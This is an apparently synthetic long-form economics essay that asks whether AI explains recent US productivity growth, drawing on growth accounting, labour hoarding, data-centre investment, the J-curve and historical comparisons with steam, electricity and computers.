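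Suppose instead that growth had risen from 1.5 to 2.5 percent and stayed there. The measured 2.1 percent is slightly closer to the new rate than to the old one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 52 percent, so a full year of data barely changes the estimate. Yet a lasting rise of one percentage point would make people about a third richer after thirty years than they would be without it.

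A gradual acceleration lies between these cases. If growth started at 1.5 percent and rose by one percentage point every year, output per hour would be two standard errors above its old path after about two and a half years, or a little over three if the standard deviation is 3 points. Growth would have reached 4 to 5 percent by then. Recent growth rates of 3.2 percent for 2024, 2.3 percent for 2025 and 2.1 percent for the latest year do not appear to fit this pattern. They are evidence against a gradual acceleration that began in early 2024, but one that began in 2026 would not be detectable yet.

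Only three quarters of data have appeared since 1 January 2026, the date Stripe chose, and growth in them averaged a little over 2 percent. That is enough data to detect a rise of at least about 2.3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 2 points, or about 3.5 if it is 3. The statistics therefore contradict a jump to double-digit growth on that date, but they cannot rule out a smaller change that might still be the largest in half a century.

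Official statistics may miss some of what AI produces, because new or better software is hard to price. The Cleveland Fed accepts that the figures may understate growth, but notes that a constant error would not hide a change in trend. Only a growing error would, and it could easily hide a rise of half a percentage point. To hide growth of 10 percent behind a reported 2 percent, however, statisticians would have to be missing four-fifths of all growth, and to have started doing so recently.

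### Other rich economies

Workers in Canada and Europe can use the same AI models as Americans, so if the tools themselves had a large effect on productivity, it should appear there too. The consultancy Capital Economics (2026) found little sign in August that AI was supporting output or productivity in Canada, although investment in information technology was accelerating and more firms were adopting AI. Earlier in the year, Capital Economics (2026) expected productivity growth in the euro area to remain slow.

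This makes it less likely that access to AI alone can produce a pickup as large as the American one. AI may still have contributed to the American pickup, since most of the spending on AI equipment has taken place in the United States and firms elsewhere may need longer to change how they work. Differences in energy costs, immigration and government spending also affect productivity, and could hide a small gain from AI in Canada or make one appear to exist in the United States.

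## Whether AI explains the recent productivity growth

Erik Brynjolfsson credits AI with much of the recent rise in American productivity growth. In a February 2026 Financial Times article, which Ma describes, he noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to have grown at an annualised 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. So much extra output from so few extra workers implied that each worker was producing more. Brynjolfsson concluded that firms were starting to see returns on earlier investment in AI, and he described a small group of "power users" whose AI agents finish in hours work that used to take weeks. But he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

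Some of this evidence soon weakened. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was only 1.4 percent, and attributes part of the shortfall to a government shutdown. Wide gaps between output growth and employment growth are also fairly common. The gap has reached at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, mostly long before firms could use AI.

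### How much growth is left for technology

Growth accounting can show how much of the rise in output per hour can be attributed to technology after subtracting the effects of extra capital and harder use of existing staff and machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) contains the figures for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Business output grew by 2.4 percent and hours worked by about 0.4 percent, so output per hour grew by 2.0 percent. Capital grew by 3.0 percent, or 2.6 percent per hour worked. If capital receives 35 percent of income, capital deepening contributed 0.35 × 2.6 = 0.9 points. That leaves 1.1 points of TFP growth, but the bank estimates that firms also used their staff and machines 1.5 percent more intensively.

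| Source of growth in output per hour | Contribution, year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour of work | 0.9 points |
| Harder use of existing staff and machines | 1.5 points |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | −0.4 points |
| Total | 2.0 points |

The result was only slightly better one quarter earlier. Utilisation-adjusted TFP had grown 0.07 percent over the year while output per hour had grown about 2.5 percent, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the economist Philip Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

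These yearly figures are rough. Within the four quarters in the table, utilisation-adjusted TFP went from growing at an annualised 2.4 percent to falling at 2.2 percent, and technology does not get worse that quickly. TFP is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the bank's estimate of how hard people are working causes an error in TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also raised its second-quarter figure for output per hour by 0.7 points since the bank made its calculation, which alone could lift the yearly TFP figure by nearly 0.2 points.

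A longer period averages out some of the noise. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, splits up growth since the start of 2023 with the same data:

| Growth per year | 2005 to 2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| TFP after removing utilisation | 0.5 percent | 0.7 percent |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point, but technology accounts for only about 0.2 points of the increase. Capital and utilisation contributed 1.3 points a year in the recent period, nearly twice as much as before. The remaining half point came from changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

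The Economist instead estimates AI's contribution from how much people use it. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Only this increase of 1.6 points matters for growth, because the hours that already involved AI had already affected productivity. Studies in real workplaces find average gains of 15 to 30 percent, which, multiplied by the increase, gives about 0.25 to 0.5 points of productivity growth. The Economist considers this estimate almost certainly too high, since it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

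Even on the generous figure, AI would explain at most half of the pickup. That figure could be right even though TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points, but only if something else slowed TFP growth over the same period.

### Why capital per hour rose although capital slowed

The San Francisco Fed attributes much of the gap between labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) to the surge in AI investment. In its view, workers so far have better tools, such as new software and more computing capacity, but the economy as a whole has not become more efficient. CSIS finds that capital grew more slowly through 2025 than between 2013 and 2019, which seems to contradict the San Francisco Fed's explanation.

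Both findings can be correct, because capital per hour of work can grow faster even when capital grows more slowly, as long as growth in hours slows more. CSIS calculates that growth in labour slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. For example, if growth in capital slowed from 3.5 to 3.0 percent and growth in hours from 1.7 to 0.4 percent, growth in capital per hour would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, and its contribution to productivity growth would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

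If AI were supplying better tools at a faster pace, total capital should have grown faster, but in this example capital deepening increases only because growth in hours worked slowed. Spending on AI equipment has surged, but it may have replaced other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points out that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that spending on other kinds of equipment has barely grown in two years.

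The slowdown in hours is therefore central to the question, and it has causes unrelated to AI. Tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, according to The Economist. Output per worker is fairly low in both industries, so losing these workers raises the national average. The same effect inflated productivity figures early in the pandemic.

CSIS argues that slower labour growth can account for the entire pickup in measured TFP, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology. Growth accounting alone cannot establish this. If output keeps growing at its old rate while labour and capital grow more slowly, the formula assigns the difference to TFP, and a technology that replaced workers would produce the same pattern. Ruling out technology would require showing that firms would not have needed the missing hours even without new technology.

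### Labour hoarding

Firms hoard labour when they keep more staff than their current work requires, usually because they expect demand to recover and want to avoid hiring again. CSIS thinks many American firms did this in 2020 and 2021 and have been returning to normal staffing since.

A firm with 110 employees and enough work for 100 raises its output per employee by 10 percent if it lays off ten people. If it makes the cuts over three years, its productivity grows by 3.2 percent a year and then stops growing. The gain is a level effect and requires no new technology.

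CSIS compared industries to test whether the slowdown in hours was better explained by AI or by firms having earlier held on to workers. If AI were the cause, growth in hours should have slowed most in industries where AI can do most of the work. CSIS used six measures of AI exposure, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' labour growth slowed most after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024. How much an industry had held on to workers through 2021 did predict the later slowdown in its labour growth, even when CSIS added each AI measure in turn to the regression.

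This is fairly good evidence that hoarding contributed to the slowdown in hours. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because CSIS reports that hoarding predicts where labour slowed, but not that it predicts where output per hour sped up. CSIS's second check, the San Francisco Fed's utilisation adjustment, is less independent than it appears. When a firm lets idle staff go, the remaining staff are busier on average, so the adjustment probably removes some of the same effect.

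The industry data end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use and most of the spending on data centres took place. CSIS acknowledges that its result rules out only effects large enough to change productivity growth across whole industries by then. AI might have added a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the exposed industries without showing up in any of the six measures.

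Other comparisons between industries give a little more support to AI as an explanation. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported in October 2025 that Goldman Sachs had found the pickup concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. The bank thought it premature to credit all of this to AI. Li uses data through 2025 to examine the four sectors with the highest AI adoption. Professional services, which include consulting and engineering, contributed more to national productivity growth than before the pandemic, and their contribution rose more than those of other sectors. The other three, information, finance and education, did not contribute more than before.

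One sector out of four is a weak pattern, though the Goldman Sachs result and the boom in business applications also point to professional services. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that productivity has grown faster in sectors highly exposed to AI, but that the trends in sectors with high, medium and low exposure have stayed much the same over time. Because the highly exposed sectors were already growing faster, their lead today is weak evidence of an AI effect unless it widens.

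Stephen Brown of Capital Economics sees clearer signs of AI's effect in the industries that supply information and communication technology. Ma reports that their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepts that these firms hired too many people during the pandemic, which would explain the earlier job cuts, but notes that the cuts continued while business was booming. He infers that AI is contributing a great deal to productivity.

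These firms use AI heavily, so he may be right about them, but they also sell it. A company that rents out computing power can double its sales by filling a new data centre with servers, which takes few extra staff. Its output per employee would rise sharply because customers wanted more AI, even if AI had not helped its own employees.

The explanation for the recent productivity growth also matters for the federal budget, because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added an AI adjustment to its productivity forecast in February 2026. CSIS warns that federal borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent gains prove temporary. By CBO's rule, each 0.1-point drop in annual productivity growth adds about $300 billion to borrowing over that period, so $2.2 trillion corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.7 points. CBO attributes only about 0.1 points to AI. Losing that part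 alone would add about $300 billion.

### AI spending as a source of demand

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, simply because companies pay to build data centres. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians estimate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because consumption and investment include goods made abroad. In an example from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, an American truck that sells for $50,000 and contains $10,000 of foreign parts adds $40,000 to GDP. Subtracting the parts only removes spending that the formula has already counted elsewhere, and does not mean that they harm the economy.

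Importing equipment greatly reduces how much investment in data centres adds to GDP. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) put the cost of installing a modern rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two-thirds of that. If the rack is imported, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so GDP rises by only $1.5 million.

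Early estimates did not account for imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and both supporters and critics of AI repeated the figure. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said instead that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

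Several economists have since estimated the contribution quarter by quarter after subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the figures from Soto and colleagues, and FXStreet's *US GDP* reports those from the investment bank TD Securities.

| Quarter | Estimate by | Net contribution to annualised GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | 0.3 points |
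| Second quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | 0.6 points |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | 0.2 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.14 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | TD Securities | −0.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 0.73 points |

The two estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 differ almost entirely because of imports. In both, investment contributes 0.7 to 0.75 points. TD Securities then subtracts 1.3 points for imported computers and semiconductors, while Soto and colleagues subtract 0.61 points for computers and their parts, after scaling the figure down because some of these imports go to consumers. Timing is also a problem, because a server that arrives in December and goes into a data centre in January counts as an import in one quarter and as equipment investment in the next. It adds to inventories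 in between, but Soto and colleagues leave inventories out.

Across the 2025 rows, the contribution averages 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points, depending on which fourth-quarter estimate one uses. Both figures are small compared with Furman's 92 percent and not far from Goldman Sachs's "basically zero." The contribution in early 2026 was much larger, about a third of that quarter's 2.1 percent growth.

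No comparable estimate exists yet for the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at 4.3 percent that quarter and business spending on equipment at 21.8 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites analysts who think imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off growth in that quarter. That figure covers only imports, and the investment in the imported equipment would offset much or all of the loss.

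These sums do not show what growth would have been without AI. Rising share prices have made many households richer, and Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research that attributes about half of consumption growth in 2025 to greater wealth. Some of that wealth depends on hopes for AI, so AI may have supported growth in ways the table omits. But data centres also compete with other projects for builders, chips and loans. The National Memo reports that computer prices, after falling for decades, rose at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Without the AI boom, other firms might have bought some of those computers and hired some of those builders.

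This kind of investment raises growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend the same amount on data centres every year, GDP stays higher but does not grow any faster. Building data centres also takes hours of work, so it raises GDP more than it raises output per hour. Strong demand could still lift productivity by keeping staff and machines busier, but only until they are fully occupied. AI spending may have caused some of the 1.5-point rise in utilisation.

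Once built, data centres also add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues report that cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack like the one above, and that running it costs about $0.2 million. A fully used rack would therefore repay its cost in about a year, and sales of computing could soon add as much to GDP as the construction did. The rental figures are based on published prices, however, and large customers often negotiate lower ones.

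How these sales enter GDP depends on who buys. A private ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre counts as an export, so both add to GDP directly. If an American insurer buys the data centre's services, the data centre's contribution to GDP rises and the insurer's falls by the same amount. GDP then rises only if the insurer produces more or needs fewer other inputs, and claims about AI and productivity usually refer to this effect.

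### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson can reply that weak TFP is to be expected early on. In a 2021 paper, he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, tracing a J-shaped curve. To use the technology well, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain people and organise their data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one.

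Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are reorganizing around AI and overstate it once the new systems are in use. For example, an insurer might have 100 employees who each settle 10 claims a day, and assign five of them for a year to redesign the work around AI. The other 95 settle 950 claims a day. Measured output per employee falls by 5 percent because the statistics include the hours of all 100 people but not the new system that five of them are building. The following year, all 100 work on claims again and settle 11 each a day. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, from 950 claims to 1,100, although the new system improved the work by only 10 percent.

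Unmeasured investment makes measured output growth too low by roughly the amount that this investment rises each year as a share of output. For growth to be understated by one point a year for three years, annual unmeasured investment would have to rise over that period by a total of 3 percent of output, or about $900 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Large technology companies' entire capital spending in 2025 was only about a third of that, according to forecasts that Carpinelli and colleagues cite. If all of this investment were staff time, every American worker would have to spend about two hours of a 40-hour week on reorganisation.

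Hiding 0.3 percentage points of growth a year would take about 40 minutes a week, which is easier to believe. The J-curve could therefore plausibly hide a modest effect of AI, but it is unlikely to hide one large enough to put growth on a new path.

It is doubtful that firms have reorganised even that much. The Economist concludes that reorganisation has barely begun, citing a study in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity. If so, there is little unmeasured investment, and AI has not yet done much for productivity, though large gains may still come.

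Other measurement problems could hide gains. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a consultancy uses AI to write twice as many reports and halves its price, its revenue stays the same, and its output will appear unchanged unless the price index records the cut. Better measurement could also lower estimates of TFP growth. Imported servers add to American capital but very little to American output. If official prices miss some of the improvement in servers, firms have more capital than the statistics show, and TFP accounts for even less of the growth in output per hour.

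So far, the TFP data also fit poorly with Brynjolfsson's claim that firms moved into the harvest phase of the J-curve in 2025. In that phase, measured TFP should grow faster than technology actually improves, but utilisation-adjusted TFP was roughly flat over the year to early 2026 and fell over the year to mid-2026. These figures are noisy, and the strong third quarter may improve them.

A proponent of the J-curve could answer that the productivity gains will come later. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, and says only that there may or may not be a J-curve. Without a date for the gains, the theory is compatible with any result, because its proponents can attribute weak TFP to continuing investment and strong TFP to the gains having begun.

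Evidence from firms could refute the hidden-investment explanation sooner than national statistics can. Surveys could measure how much staff time goes into redesigning work. If that amount stayed small while TFP stayed weak, hidden investment could not be the reason for the weakness. If the explanation is right, firms that reorganised early should be past the dip in productivity by now and ahead of similar firms that waited. In a trial by Kim and colleagues, startups that learned how others had reorganised earned far more revenue, but they had few old routines to replace, so an established company would be a better test. The explanation also implies that the gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI should widen, which Soto and colleagues also list as a sign of broader change.

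An effect on national TFP will take longer to detect. A lasting one-point rise in growth takes about four years to detect in output per hour, and TFP is at least as hard to measure. If Brynjolfsson is right that earlier investment in AI began to raise productivity in 2025, utilisation-adjusted TFP should be growing clearly faster than its old rate of 0.5 percent a year by about 2029. If it is not, and firms' spending on reorganisation has levelled off by then, his reading of the 2025 figures was wrong.

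## How earlier technological revolutions looked in the data

The J-curve argument is based on earlier technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all spread for years before measured productivity grew noticeably faster, so weak productivity figures today need not mean that AI has failed. The strength of this argument depends on what happened in those earlier cases, and economic historians have changed their minds about some of that history.

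### The Industrial Revolution

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first comprehensive estimates of British output for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In their figures, growth accelerated sharply after about 1785, and output per person rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the estimates in the 1980s. Crafts put the rise at only 29 percent (Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*), which lowers annual growth per person from 0.9 percent to less than 0.4 percent. The revisions hardly changed the estimates for the mid-nineteenth century, so the British economy of 1760 must have been about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole had thought.

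The first estimates of British growth in the eighteenth century went wrong because almost nobody had recorded output. In a review of Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, Harley explains that they used population to estimate most of farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their eighteenth-century index, and foreign trade to estimate much of manufacturing. Their measure of the economy therefore sped up whenever population or trade did. Their own industry figures should have raised doubts, because textile output grew by a third between 1770 and 1800 while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled, even though textiles was the industry famous for its growth.

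*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares growth accounts from the early 1980s, which still relied on Deane and Cole for the early decades, with accounts based on newer data.

| Period | Output growth, old | Output growth, new | TFP growth, old | TFP growth, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 1.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
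| 1800 to 1830 | 2.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1830 to late 1850s | 2.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1856 to 1873 | 2.2 percent | 2.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |

In the old accounts, productivity took off soon after 1800, but in the new ones it climbs slowly and peaks after 1856, nearly ninety years after James Watt patented his steam engine. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* uses separate sources, the prices of labour and other inputs instead of quantities of output, and also finds slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800.

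Even with centuries of hindsight, the date when British growth sped up is uncertain. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth in output per person rose from 0.27 percent a year between 1707 and 1822 to 1.03 percent afterwards. They chose 1822 by looking at the series and then trying nearby dates. An earlier study they cite, using much the same data, put the breaks at 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills smooth the series with a filter instead of choosing dates, the differences in trend growth are never statistically significant at the usual levels. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that productivity growth rose from 2 percent per decade before 1800 to 5 percent per decade after 1810. An earlier draft put the rates at 3 and 6 percent and the change around 1770.

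People living through the Industrial Revolution had little chance of recognizing it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the age, all expected growth to reach a limit. Smith thought that Holland was already close to the greatest wealth its land and situation allowed, and that England would follow. His forecast was sensible, because the Dutch economy had stalled. An economist in 1830 with today's best figures would have done no better, because output per hour had grown by 0.29 percent a year since 1800, barely faster than the 0.25 percent a year from 1700 to 1760.

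Smith and Ricardo worried that land was a bottleneck to growth. It supplied food, firewood, fodder for working animals and most raw materials, so more of one meant less of another. Wrigley calculates that plants in the United Kingdom could capture at most as much energy each year as 40 million tons of coal contain, and people could use only part of that. British mines produced over 20 million tons of coal a year in the early nineteenth century and 287 million in 1913. But coal supplied only heat until steam engines could turn heat into motion, and early engines wasted most of the heat. Crafts reports that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth before 1830.

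The new industries were also too small to raise overall growth quickly. Wrigley cites a calculation by the historian Joel Mokyr in which a modern sector starts at 10 percent of an economy and grows by 4 percent a year, while the rest grows by 1 percent. The two sectors take about 74 years to become equal in size, and overall growth rises from 1.3 to 2.5 percent a year in that time. The calculation leaves out Baumol's cost disease, which would slow this rise further by shrinking the modern sector's share of the economy if its goods became cheap enough.

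Wrigley concludes that the period was remarkable because growth did not slow. England's population was growing by as much as 1.7 percent a year, which in earlier centuries would probably have made people poorer. Coal removed the limit that would have stopped growth, but growth did not speed up until decades later. This is the best historical support for Jones's suggestion that a great invention can matter enormously without changing the growth rate.

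### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts from the shafts drove the machines. When factories adopted electricity, many kept this arrangement and installed a few motors, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. Power became somewhat cheaper, but the building and the work stayed the same.

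The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factories without heavy shafts to support could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, so materials moved through faster. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

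| Date | Electricity in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1884 | First motor in a factory |
| About 1900 | Under 5 percent of the power driving machines |
| 1919 | Just over 50 percent |
| 1929 | Nearly 80 percent |

The first and last dates come from Devine (1983), and the figure for 1900 comes from *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about the economic historian Paul David. For about thirty years, TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Growth rose to more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, then slowed to about 2 percent.

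Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Most had steam-powered plants that still worked, and replacing them early did not pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced small generators inside factories. Labour was also plentiful while more than a million Europeans arrived each year. The war and then new immigration laws curbed this immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. High wages and easy investment gave firms a reason to build the new electrified factories.

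Electricity's contribution is hard to isolate because so much else was changing at once. David and Wright point out that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect from a common cause. The economist Richard Langlois, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), sees the breadth of the gains as a reason to credit America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones. Broad gains are consistent with either explanation, since a better business climate would also reach most industries. David and Wright's stronger evidence is that output per unit of capital rose most where factories electrified most.

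International comparisons weaken the case that electricity alone caused the American productivity surge. By the late 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Their TFP growth had also risen, from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, but it never came near the American rate. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity gain from it. David and Wright attribute part of the American lead to the supply of high school graduates, who could keep learning new routines. Electricity probably made the surge possible, but the size of the gains depended on other conditions in each country.

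The surge also looks much smaller in the economy as a whole. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy. Income per person stayed close to the 2 percent trend that Jones draws since 1880.

Americans in the 1920s could see the new factories, but they had no official national accounts to check for a change in growth. About forty years later, in the introduction to John Kendrick's 1961 history of US productivity, the economist Solomon Fabricant wrote that the change in trend after the First World War was among the most interesting facts in the data.

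### Computers and Solow's remark

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had been slow since 1973, although firms had been buying computers throughout. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

Paul David (1989) answered with the history of electricity, suggesting that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos. Computers were also scarcer than they looked. David and Wright report that computers and other office machines supplied at most 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and that the share reached about 14 percent only in 1990. By their comparison, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through American manufacturing at the start of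 the twentieth century.

Productivity growth nearly doubled during a boom that economists usually date from 1995 to 2004. In the 2010s it was back at its old rate, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Ten years of faster growth left output per hour about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, so the boom seems to have raised the level of productivity substantially without permanently changing its growth rate.

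Experts were slow to recognise both the start and the end of the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s. When David and Wright presented their paper in July 1999, about four years into the boom, they still described faster productivity growth as a future possibility and argued that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. Their caution was reasonable, since the regime model gives no clear answer even with today's revised data, cut off at 1997. Professional forecasters were optimistic by 2004, just as the boom was ending.

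British workers used the same computers, but their productivity growth did not accelerate. In Crafts's figures, UK output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2007. It then almost stopped growing, which Crafts considers unprecedented in British history. Computers might have prevented an earlier slowdown in Britain, but that effect would not have appeared as an acceleration.

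### Growth over thousands of years

The three episodes cover a short stretch of history. Over a much longer span, growth has accelerated. World output once took centuries to double, and it now doubles every 20 to 25 years. Some researchers extrapolate this pattern and conclude that another large acceleration is due.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models economic history as three modes of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and then industry, each about a hundred times faster than the last. If the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. Growth would stay steady until the change came, so it would be hard to tell from earlier statistics how close it was.

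David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) describes one continuous acceleration, with random shocks added. Without the shocks, a model of this kind has the form:

growth rate = constant × Y^B

Y is world output. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × the current annual growth rate) years. With B at 0.5 and growth at 3 percent a year, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that growth is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast.

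In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explains why growth might accelerate. Doubling the number of farms, tools and farmers roughly doubles the harvest. The extra people also have ideas, which everyone can use at once, so the harvest more than doubles. For most of history, more food led to more people, who produced still more food and ideas, so growth gradually sped up.

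The data behind such curves are very poor. Nobody measured output for most of the span, and the early figures largely combine guesses about population with an assumed income near subsistence. A curve fitted to them may mostly reflect those assumptions, as Deane and Cole's index reflected population and trade. Even for Britain, one of the best-documented economies of the eighteenth century, estimates of growth later fell by more than half. Hanson's modes are also separated by only two transitions, far too few to predict the timing of a third.

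Recent data are much better, and they fit badly with continuous acceleration. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. Output has more than quadrupled since 1970, so if B were 0.5, the growth rate should have more than doubled.

Besiroglu argues that the loop broke because people stopped turning extra output into larger families as countries became richer. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output into chips that run more AI workers. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the long curve much less useful for forecasting. If the loop broke in the twentieth century, the date of the next acceleration depends on when AI can replace human workers, which we can't estimate from ancient population figures.

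Extrapolation has misled careful people before. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams projected the doubling of coal output, and five years later he predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But British coal output peaked in 1913.

Hanson had earlier reached a different forecast by modelling the supply of investment. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he expected very fast growth in about a century and a half. He doubted that one invention could bring it sooner, because that invention would have to improve nearly every kind of capital. Almost free electricity, for example, would change little in the short term, since consumers pay mostly for its delivery.

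### How far the comparison with AI holds

The historical delays are little help in estimating when an effect of AI should appear. Steam took at least sixty years from Watt's patent of 1769 to show up in the growth data, electricity thirty-five from the first factory motor, and computers about twenty-five from the first microprocessor in 1971. This apparent shortening depends on the starting dates chosen. Counted from the commercial machines of the early 1950s, computers took longer than electricity, so the pattern is weak evidence that AI will take fifteen years or less. The starting date for AI is just as open to choice.

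These technologies are also famous because they succeeded. Productivity figures were weak before the booms of the 1920s and the 1990s, but they would also be weak after an invention that never amounted to much. David and Wright note that the history behind their own analogy can justify patience but cannot show that a surge must come.

Trend growth per person in Britain rose by about 0.8 percentage points after 1822, and the computer boom added about 1.4 points to US productivity growth for a decade. If AI resembles these technologies, it is reasonable to expect a roughly similar gain rather than double-digit growth.

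AI might become able to do most human thinking, which no earlier machine could do. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced calculation and filing. People moved to work that the machines could not do, including the research that produced the next machines. Even the vast automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate has taken place since 1950 did not raise the growth rate. Historical growth rates cannot settle what would happen if a machine could do most human thinking, because human thought remained scarce in every earlier episode.

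## Tests that combine several indicators

If machines began to replace human thought on a large scale, growth would speed up, workers would receive a shrinking share of the economy's income, and computers would make up a growing share of its equipment. An ordinary boom also speeds up growth but need not have the other two effects, so checking several such predictions together can separate explanations that look alike in growth figures.

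The economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). A draft from January 2017, Nordhaus (2017), reports the result of each test, and its history of US productivity shows why growth alone is a poor guide. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s. In 1955, an economist who looked only at that series might have expected more than half a century of acceleration to continue, but by the 1970s TFP growth had become very slow.

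### How growth runs away in Nordhaus's model

The model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which means computers, software and similar equipment. Technology makes this capital more effective every year. Output then grows as follows:

growth in output = capital's share × growth in effective capital + labour's share × growth in labour

Suppose effective capital grows by 15 percent a year and the workforce stays the same size. Output then grows by 6 percent a year if capital receives 40 percent of income, and by 12 percent if it receives 80 percent. The extra output also pays for more capital, so effective capital starts to grow faster.

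Capital's share of income rises only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Firms then respond to better machines by using so many more of them that capital's share climbs towards 100 percent. If the elasticity is below one, the share falls towards zero, and so does growth in income per person.

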